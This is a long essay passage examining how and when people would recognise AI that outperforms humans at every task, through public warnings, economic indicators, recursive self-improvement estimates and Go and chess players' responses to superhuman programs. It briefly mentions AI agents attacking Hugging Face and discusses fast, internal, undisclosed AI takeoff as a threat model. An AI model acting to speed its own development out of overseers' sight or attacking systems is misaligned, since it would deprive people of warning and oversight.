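Once a few people have spoken, the rest may split into sides. According to Grace, most people care mainly about criticism from their own community, so a fear can come to mark which side someone is on, with one side embarrassed to express it and the other embarrassed not to. Granovetter's simple model leaves this out because it assumes that every additional speaker encourages everyone else. If some people go quiet when their opponents start to agree with them, each side can reach common knowledge of its own opinion without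 the country ever reaching common knowledge of what people overall believe.

Others have proposed deciding in advance which signals should trigger a response. The forum post *security mindset fire alarms and trigger signatures* suggests a graded system in which weak signals lead to small responses, and only the strongest would stop research on AGI. It compares this to card-payment rules, which require businesses to add safeguards once they process a certain number of transactions. Grace recommends choosing measurable thresholds before anyone has a reason to argue about them, and getting respected institutions to endorse both the thresholds and the response.

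OpenAI's "Critical" category, which led to its announcement about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, works a little like this. But it covers dangerous abilities, and nobody runs a similar system for AI that outperforms humans at every task.

The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people had proposed various achievements as signs that AGI was close, but never widely agreed on any of them, and that AI has since reached them without most people concluding that AGI is close. It also reports that some people saw ChatGPT's release as a partial alarm, because public awareness and work on AI safety increased afterwards. The release changed what many people were willing to discuss, but it didn't settle how close AGI was. The explainer's two observations fit Grace's account about as well as Yudkowsky's.

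### The warnings of 2026

Yudkowsky predicted that in the last years before AGI, the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles against worrying about extinction. He was wrong about several of the most important groups. In July 2026, staff of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Geoffrey Hinton briefed Congress on his own warnings.

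Granovetter's model would predict endorsements this rapid if company leaders had been waiting for each other. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, so its chief executive has a good reason not to speak first. But the leaders may also have reached the same view separately, after a summer in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the order in which they spoke doesn't show who influenced whom.

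Yudkowsky also thought that people would hardly dare to say AGI was within ten years until very shortly before it came. People now say so openly, and by 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus was less than ten years away. Either AGI is very close, or he was too pessimistic about what people would be willing to say.

He was more clearly right that disagreement would continue. Within days of Amodei's essay, Axios reported President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. Someone who thought AI was weak would be unlikely to choose that name, so the dispute between Trump and Amodei seems to have been much more about what to do than about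 what AI could do. Hiroshima is an extreme example of the same distinction. Grace points out that the bombing could have made everyone take nuclear weapons seriously at once, yet Japan had not surrendered when the second bomb fell three days later.

The forecasting studies described earlier provide a baseline for the wider public's views. About 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem at the end of 2025, and by spring 2026 members of the public on the LEAP panel had hardly raised their estimate of AI's effect on society. Both results predate the July letter and the September essay, so they can't show how either affected public opinion.

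The 0.6% figure measures concern, while the LEAP estimate is closer to a belief about capability. If concern rose to 6% and the LEAP estimate stayed the same, the warnings would have made people more worried without changing what they expected of AI. That is the more likely result, because the warnings were about danger and speed. A voter who hears that AI might kill everyone does not learn whether it can care for a frail person at home. Even if both figures rose, it would be hard to attribute the change to the warnings, since OpenAI released Astra and announced its Navier–Stokes proof in the same weeks as Amodei's essay.

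To find out whether people are keeping their views to themselves, pollsters would have to ask respondents whether they think AI outperforms humans at every task and what share of other people they think would agree. Suppose 60% said yes to the first question, but the average answer to the second was 20%. Publishing the results might then partly serve as an alarm, because people who would speak up only if at least 30% of others agreed would learn that 60% already did.

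## Whether the economy would show it first

If AI has to transform the economy before it can outperform humans at every task, nearly everyone will get a warning. Even people who ignore benchmarks, company announcements and their neighbours' opinions would notice a pay cut or the loss of their job.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for such a warning in 2018. AI Impacts quotes his prediction of "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it does. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Output that doubles in *n* years grows each year by

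2^(1/*n*) − 1

which is 9% for eight years, 19% for four, 41% for two and 100% for one. At 3% a year, roughly the usual rate for the world, a doubling takes 23 years. Even the eight-year doubling would mean about three times normal growth for most of a decade.

Christiano argued that before people can build an extremely powerful AI, they can build a slightly worse one, which would still be extremely useful. Companies would sell it, so output would surge while the better version was still in development. He thought AI that could produce 50% growth would probably come years, rather than months, before AI that could produce 100%. In his view, most technologies have developed this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

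His prediction could come true and still give less than four years' notice. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can fully replace human work and whose output triples every year. The table applies this to an economy in which human output stays at 100:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
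| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would make it a full doubling. But AI adds only 2.4% in year 1, which could be mistaken for ordinary growth in a good year. Growth looks clearly unusual only from year 2, about two years before the one-year doubling begins.

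### Slow adoption and late evidence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect even more time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their joint work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He notes that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, a figure that predates the agents of 2026. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt.

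The later stages can be slow even when the product is easy to access. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan cited Sam Altman's admission that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan doesn't expect self-improving AI to be an exception.

The economy of early 2026 fitted Kapoor and Narayanan's account. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay from their newsletter, reports that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts this part of their case. He points to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI.

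If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have decades to adapt, and the change will be visible throughout. But slow adoption also makes the economy a late indicator of what AI can do. Suppose firms take ten years to put each new ability to use. In the invented list of ten tasks, AI surpasses people at the last one in year 23. The economy in year 23 would reflect only the abilities AI had by year 13, which cover eight of the tasks. It would reflect all ten only in year 33. People would see AI change their work for two decades without knowing in advance when it would surpass them at every task.

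The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is not a continuation of earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because slow adoption is stronger evidence about firms and regulators than about the limits of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument that AI can't get far ahead of its use. Second Thoughts explains their view that researchers learn what to improve from what happens when people use AI for real work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Both accounts are probably right about some tasks. The unreleased model that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem could reach its proof without customers because a computer could check it. But an AI that manages a company or cares for a frail person has to learn from situations that a laboratory can't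 easily reproduce.

### How AI could improve without much economic growth

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) debate, Yudkowsky predicted that world output would stay on its usual trend until a superintelligent AI abruptly ended the world. One of his reasons is that factors other than ability often limit economic growth. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval take most of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. An AI might also drive well but not be allowed on the roads.

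He also denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but are nowhere near travelling to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies work hard to make even their weaker systems useful. This reply is convincing for products that companies want to sell, but less so for AI that still needs a person to complete each job, since the last missing skill may hold back most of the benefit.

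Output statistics would also understate very large improvements in AI. Suppose an economy spends $50 of every $100 on goods and services that AI can produce and the other $50 on those it can't, and people want the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, what used to cost $100 now costs $55, so the economy can produce 82% more. If AI makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the cost falls to just over $50, and output can rise by almost 100%. The second AI is a thousand times better at its half of the work, but total output is only about 10% higher than with the first.

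Companies could also use their best systems for AI research before selling them widely. Tom Davidson considered the consequences in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and did the same for AI research alone:

| From 20% to 100% of | Chance of less than 3 years | Chance of less than 10 years |
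|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks in the world economy | About 50% | About 80% |
| Tasks in AI research | About 30% | About 70% |

The first interval is likely to be shorter because Davidson expects that when the wider economy reaches 20%, AI research will be well past that level and AI will be speeding up its own development. On his numbers, someone who waits for signs in the wider economy should expect less notice than someone who watches the laboratories. These are one researcher's estimates from 2023, and they leave out physical work.

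### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any increase in staff or computing power. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. This loop accelerates by itself if

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

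where *r* is the percentage gain in training efficiency from 1% more research effort, *e* is the gain in research effort from better AI, and *c* is the gain in AI ability from more efficient training. Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They put *c* at 6.5, measuring ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index. So *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

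They compare this threshold with what Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

At 15% per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also think overall research productivity rises by less, because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

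An average can hide a recent increase, though. If each of the first eight points had added 3% and each of the last eight had added 15%, the total gain would still be just under fourfold, and the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They stress that the data behind the calculation are very uncertain.

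AI companies' own figures show rapid growth in the use of AI for research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 Claude models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

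Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is compatible with Claude doing 26% of the work. If Claude finished its share instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, AI would have to take over at least half of the work or greatly speed up the people doing the rest.

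Other limits may matter more than labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, the easiest improvements may run out, and much past progress may have come from better data. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI could also speed up AI research without raising economic output. Cunningham and colleagues think the first self-sustaining acceleration would probably come in work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. As long as it stayed there, people would remain better at many other tasks, and the public would be right to infer from unchanged output that AI did not yet outperform humans at everything. The public would be surprised if this progress suddenly spread to other tasks. They mention that this could happen if an AI built to score well on benchmarks discovered a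 way to learn new skills from very few examples.

Official figures could come too late if AI speeds up research. Suppose the last improvements would take a year at today's pace. If AI made research ten times as fast, they would take about five weeks. The US government publishes its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so all of these improvements could be made before it publishes figures for the quarter in which they began.

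Such secrecy is harder to keep if a developer needs income from sales to buy more chips, which are expensive, because its customers would see its progress. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that investors, rather than customers, provide most of the money AI companies spend. A company whose investors believe in its internal results could keep going for some time without selling its best model.

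### Counting the firms that use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The Census Bureau has asked American firms whether they used AI "in producing goods and services" in the previous two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the results published in November 2025 that AI use, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Use had fallen sharply at firms with more than 250 employees.

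Other surveys give far higher figures. They include one published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (@IT, *AIで生産性は上がらない？*, 2026), one by the US Chamber of Commerce (Texas Border Business, *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*, 2026), and one by Goldman Sachs (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
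|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | American firms, weighted by employment | 11% |
| US Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | Small American businesses | 66% |
| NBER, November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives of about 6,000 firms in four countries | 69% (78% in the US) |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 small businesses from its training programme | 86% |

Businesses that joined a training programme are probably keener on new tools than most. These totals also don't separate light use from heavy use, so a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that gives most of its work to agents. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

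The Census figures come out within weeks, and Goldman Sachs published its results about two months after asking, but neither is a good measure of AI's ability. Every firm could adopt AI just because it was cheap and convenient, and the share of firms using it could stay at 11% even if an unreleased model outperformed everyone.

### Productivity and jobs

Productivity is also an imperfect test, although a firm gains little from a tool that doesn't work. In the NBER survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average effect was a 0.29% rise in sales per employee. The AI could have been of little use. Firms may also have passed their savings on to customers through lower prices, as they have to when competitors can buy the same AI, and sales per employee would then understate the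 gain.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The results appeared about a month after the survey ended, but they describe a period that began in 2023, when AI was much weaker. In the speech *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, called AI's effect on productivity growth uncertain and said policymakers needed to look for early indicators.

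AI's effects may appear early in young workers' jobs, since employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anybody. Payroll records could show within months that young people in the occupations most exposed to AI were falling behind their peers in other work, but researchers would need longer to work out the cause. Such a gap could also arise because technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would affect many of the same occupations.

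Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would show only that employers thought AI was good enough for junior work, or soon would be. It is weak evidence about whether AI can match an experienced worker, let alone the best one. Answers to job surveys also depend heavily on who asks. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses and lobbies on AI regulation, reports that 47% of small businesses say AI is creating jobs. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 5% of businesses using AI had added positions because of it and 6% had cut them.

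### Code and revenue

In software, researchers can compare how much people produce with how much reaches users. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers estimated that their productivity had risen only fourfold, so the increase in lines of code is probably larger than the real benefit.

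More code also doesn't guarantee more finished products, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. Downloads are a poor measure of ability too. People have only so much time for new apps, so even a programming AI better than any human might not raise downloads much. Public code archives record activity almost immediately, but the amount of activity doesn't show whether the code is good.

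AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though the rate has been very different at a few companies, such as Anthropic. Outsiders see revenue figures only occasionally.

If AI companies together earned 0.1% of world output and their revenue kept tripling every year, it would pass 1% in a little over two years, close to year 0 in the table of AI output. Revenue can understate the value of AI's work, since users often get more from a chatbot than they pay for it. Still, Christiano's four-year doubling had not visibly begun in 2026.

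Revenue also depends on a model's popularity and price, not just its ability. It rises when more people subscribe to the same model, and it can fall when a competitor offers an equally good one for less. A model used only inside the company that built it earns nothing directly.

Ordinary economic growth in 2026 can't settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Narayanan and Kapoor, because Yudkowsky would expect it just before a sudden change and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it decades before the change is complete. A more useful indicator would be how much clients pay the best people for work they could also give to AI. If companies stopped paying extra for the most successful lawyers, architects and programmers while still legally free to hire whomever they liked, that would be evidence that AI had matched the best people in those professions. This evidence would appear one profession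 at a time, and only after clients had been allowed to try the AI.

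## How people respond to being outperformed

Go and chess professionals have worked for years in fields where machines beat all of them. They are a small and unusual group, but researchers can compare millions of their moves from before and after AI overtook them.

### Go after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, more than three years after he lost to AlphaGo. He said that even if he became the number one player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He also had reasons unrelated to AI. According to the technology site Futurism, he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and as a South Korean he couldn't play in the Chinese or Japanese leagues.

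Lee said in a 2024 interview, relayed by the Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, that he could no longer enjoy playing. In August 2026 he told the Korean reporter 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*, that he had learned Go as an art without right answers and had hoped to show others new ways to play. Once AI arrived, he said, players were in effect studying from an answer sheet, and the work lost its meaning for him. He calls himself the first person to lose a job to AI, although nobody dismissed him. Since retiring he has written, lectured, designed board games and taught at a university, and he is still looking for a main occupation.

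Most professionals kept playing, even though none of them has a realistic chance against the best programs. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, notes that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict how often one player beats another, so a player rated 3,900 should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^((5185 − 3900)/400)) ≈ 0.0006

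or about one game in 1,600. Yet the database that Beheim used contains 31,559 games between humans from 2016 to the middle of 2024. He thinks AI has helped Go, because Lee's defeat brought it publicity and the programs are good teachers.

Players also improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, the program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality score is

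100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the human's move)

with both chances in percent. A score of 100 means that the player did as well as the program. Quality had changed little in 66 years, then rose by about 0.6 points after 2016 and 2017. This sounds tiny, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. By KataGo's estimate, a player at the new standard would gain about 18 percentage points (30 × 0.6) over the opening against someone at the old one.

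Shin and colleagues also looked at the move in each game that first produced a sequence nobody had played before. These new moves came earlier in the game after AI arrived, and their quality rose the most:

| Average quality, compared with other moves before AI | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, a professional who left the known path usually paid for it. Afterwards, the cost of doing so almost disappeared.

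Memorising the program's moves can't fully explain Go players' improvement. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position new to both players.

A comparison of dates can't prove that AI caused the improvement. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, provide better evidence. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises research which found that these players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found that younger players gained more than older ones. Lee thinks the strongest players use AI best and have pulled further ahead of the rest, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은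 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

The programs changed the opening of the game less than this might suggest. Beheim compared the first two moves of 118,348 human games played since 1600. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but by the most recent years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. These rates compare each year with the one before, so the slowdown doesn't mean that players went back to their old openings. It is also compatible with Shin and colleagues' findings, since a player can try new ideas at move 15 after two ordinary first moves.

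### Chess

Chess computers became stronger over decades, and top players improved at a steadier pace. Bilalić and colleagues studied 11.6 million decisions by elite players from 1985 to 2021. They conclude that the quality of play mostly rose steadily and that the neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the very best players, although their introduction claims two marked jumps. Only the youngest top players gained sharply in the late 1990s, when strong programs and the internet became widely available. The record for the youngest grandmaster fell from 15 years and 6 months in 1958 to 12 years and 4 months.

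Chess is also more popular now than when humans were the best at it. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Many of those accounts are inactive. The pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players, but those players evidently weren't put off by programs that no human can beat.

### Mathematicians and programmers

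So far, mathematicians and programmers are reacting to AI that outperforms them at only part of their work. In May 2025 about 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley to write problems for FrontierMath Tier 4 that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia, gave the model a problem he considered suitable for a doctoral student and watched it find the solution in about ten minutes. He told Scientific American that he found this frightening. That December he joined Axiom, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics.

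In February 2026, eleven other mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their unpublished research, to test AI models. That autumn, Anders Hansen's team checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematicians in these examples joined AI companies, tested models or checked their results, and none of them gave up the subject. But they are well known and have secure careers, and a student who decided not to start a doctorate because of AI would not appear in the news.

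There is more systematic evidence on programmers, although much of it comes from AI companies. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many were pleased that they could take on more kinds of work, but some worried about losing technical skills. Some missed writing code themselves, while others realised that they had only ever cared about the finished program. Because they worked for a company that sells AI, they probably liked AI more than most programmers do.

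Andrej Karpathy wrote in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was one of the best-informed people in the field, so ignorance of AI can't explain the feeling. He concluded that he had new tools to learn, not that he should stop. The programmers who refused to join METR's follow-up trial seem to feel the same way, since they turned down paid work to keep using AI. Lee Sedol, by contrast, left professional Go, where he had to play without it.

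### Experiments on effort and self-esteem

In an experiment by Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), 60 people competed with a robot at a dull counting task over ten rounds. Their odds of winning a cash prize depended on how well they did compared with the robot. When the robot performed better, people worked slightly less hard, rated themselves as less competent and liked the robot less. Larger prizes made no detectable difference to effort.

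The experiment had no human opponent, so it can't show whether an equally good person would have been just as discouraging. There is disputed evidence from golf that one might. The economist Jennifer Brown found that leading professionals took 0.8 more strokes per tournament when Tiger Woods was playing. Connolly and Rendleman reanalysed the golf data and found no good evidence of such an effect.

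Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked participants to imagine workers losing their jobs either to robots or to other humans. Most preferred that other people's jobs go to humans. When they thought about their own job, the preference reversed, because losing it to a machine hurt their self-esteem less. They also thought being replaced by a machine was worse for their economic future. This makes sense, because someone who loses a job to a better colleague can look for the same work elsewhere, but a machine that can do the job for one employer can do it for all of them.

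These results are compatible, because competing with a strong robot can make people feel less competent than competing with a weak one, and still hurt less than competing with a human. But participants in Granulo's studies were mostly imagining losing a job, and people are often bad at predicting how they would feel.

Working with AI can also affect motivation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did better work with a chatbot's help, but the improvement didn't carry over when they then did a different task alone. They also found the second task more boring and felt less motivated than people who had worked alone throughout. They may have felt this way more because the work got harder than because they felt inferior to the chatbot.

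These effects all appeared within a single session or in imagined situations, so the experiments can't show whether people would still feel discouraged after a year. The Go players' results suggest that skilled people can keep working hard for much longer than that.

### What people expect AI to do to them

Surveys show what people expect, which may be quite different from what happens. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences, between August and October. Stanford HAI gives their answers on what AI will do to the number of jobs in the United States over 20 years:

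| Expected effect | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Not much difference | 14% | 33% |
| More jobs | 5% | 19% |
| Not sure | 16% | 10% |

On the LEAP panel, the public expected slower progress in AI than the experts did. If the same is true of Pew's respondents, the public must have some reason other than more capable AI for expecting more job losses than experts do. People may think employers will replace workers even with mediocre AI, or that new jobs won't appear. Experts may also be too optimistic about other people's careers because AI benefits their own.

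People are less worried about their own jobs. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 56% thought it unlikely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and only 11% thought it very likely. This is consistent with the Pew result because Ipsos asked about a shorter period and surveyed a different set of countries. Someone who expects AI to affect mainly other people has less reason to prepare.

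Elon University asked 1,005 American adults in July 2025 how AI would change human abilities and traits by 2035, and had put similar questions to a group of experts. These are the shares who expected the change to be more negative than positive:

| Ability or trait | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing one's own thinking | 53% | 36% |
| Making decisions and solving problems | 48% | 30% |
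| Confidence in one's own native abilities | 43% | 48% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 42% | 39% |

The public was more pessimistic than the experts about thinking skills, but not about confidence. The numbers come from Stanford HAI's chart, which doesn't match HAI's text on some other traits, such as social and emotional intelligence, so a gap of a few points may not reflect a real difference.

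Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed similar fears with the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025. When Pew asked people to describe the main risks of AI in their own words, many wrote about people losing their abilities. One teacher wanted adults who remember a world without AI to teach children curiosity and problem-solving before the children come to rely on AI for every difficulty. Yam compared the worry to old complaints that calculators made people lazy, and thought it might fade if people came to see AI as a tool. Wiblin replied that it would remain if AI kept improving until nobody could say what the human contributed.

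### Gradual and sudden recognition

People who learn over many years that AI can outperform them have time to choose other training, change the rules and get used to the idea. The steady improvement of chess players as computers overtook them fits this. But Go players adapted to a sudden change about as well. Bilalić and colleagues report that in Choi and colleagues' data, the quality of play was stable until a free Go program came out in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years. Every professional already knew from Lee's defeat in March 2016 that AI was better, but they improved only when they could study with such a program themselves, so access seems to have mattered more than how suddenly the news came.

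Gradual recognition may also make dependence seem normal, because people give up one small task at a time and never decide to give up the skill. Some evidence for this comes from four Polish centres, where researchers followed experienced doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The patients and the workload may have changed too, so AI may not be the cause.

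Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one.

Go players became better at playing without AI's help, while these doctors and programmers seem to have become worse or learned less. The rules may explain the difference. Go professionals can't consult a program during a match, so they train with it and then play alone. In most jobs nobody forbids using AI, and an employee who practised without it would look slow.

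Society could also split into groups with different beliefs about the same AI systems. People's experience of AI already differs a great deal. In Pew's 2025 data, 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, while well over a third did so less than several times a week. Among people under 30, 62% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. These differences might divide people into lasting camps, but that is conjecture. They could also fade as AI becomes part of ordinary products, as differences in internet use did in many countries.

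The effects of finding out suddenly are even less certain, because no country has learned overnight that AI was better at everything. People might panic, or stop trusting institutions that had told them otherwise. Lee said he had expected AI to beat humans one day, but not yet, and that losing felt as if his whole world was collapsing. Other players learned of his loss the same day and are still competing.

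### Why Go may be a poor guide

Go professionals still earn an income, even though programs play better, because spectators and sponsors want to see people play each other. Few people care as much whether a human wrote their insurance policy. Some work is closer to Go, such as live music and perhaps the care of a frail person who wants human company. People might still be paid to do that work long after AI does it better.

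Most people have already been outperformed. The world's 300th-best Go player knew of 299 better players before AlphaGo became another. Lee Sedol, who had been among the very best, had more to lose. If most people care as little about rank as ordinary club players must, their self-esteem might survive AI that outperformed them at every task. But the effect on their income could be far larger than the effect on their rank, because a company can run as many copies of an AI as its computers allow, while 299 stronger players can play only so many games.

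Lee could also leave Go for other work. In 2019 no machine could write his books, teach his students or design his board games as well as a person could. A programmer who loses work to AI today can still retrain as an electrician. If AI outperformed humans at every task, neither could switch to work that people still did better. They might find work that people preferred a human to do, or that a human could do more cheaply, but we can't infer from Go how many such jobs there would be.
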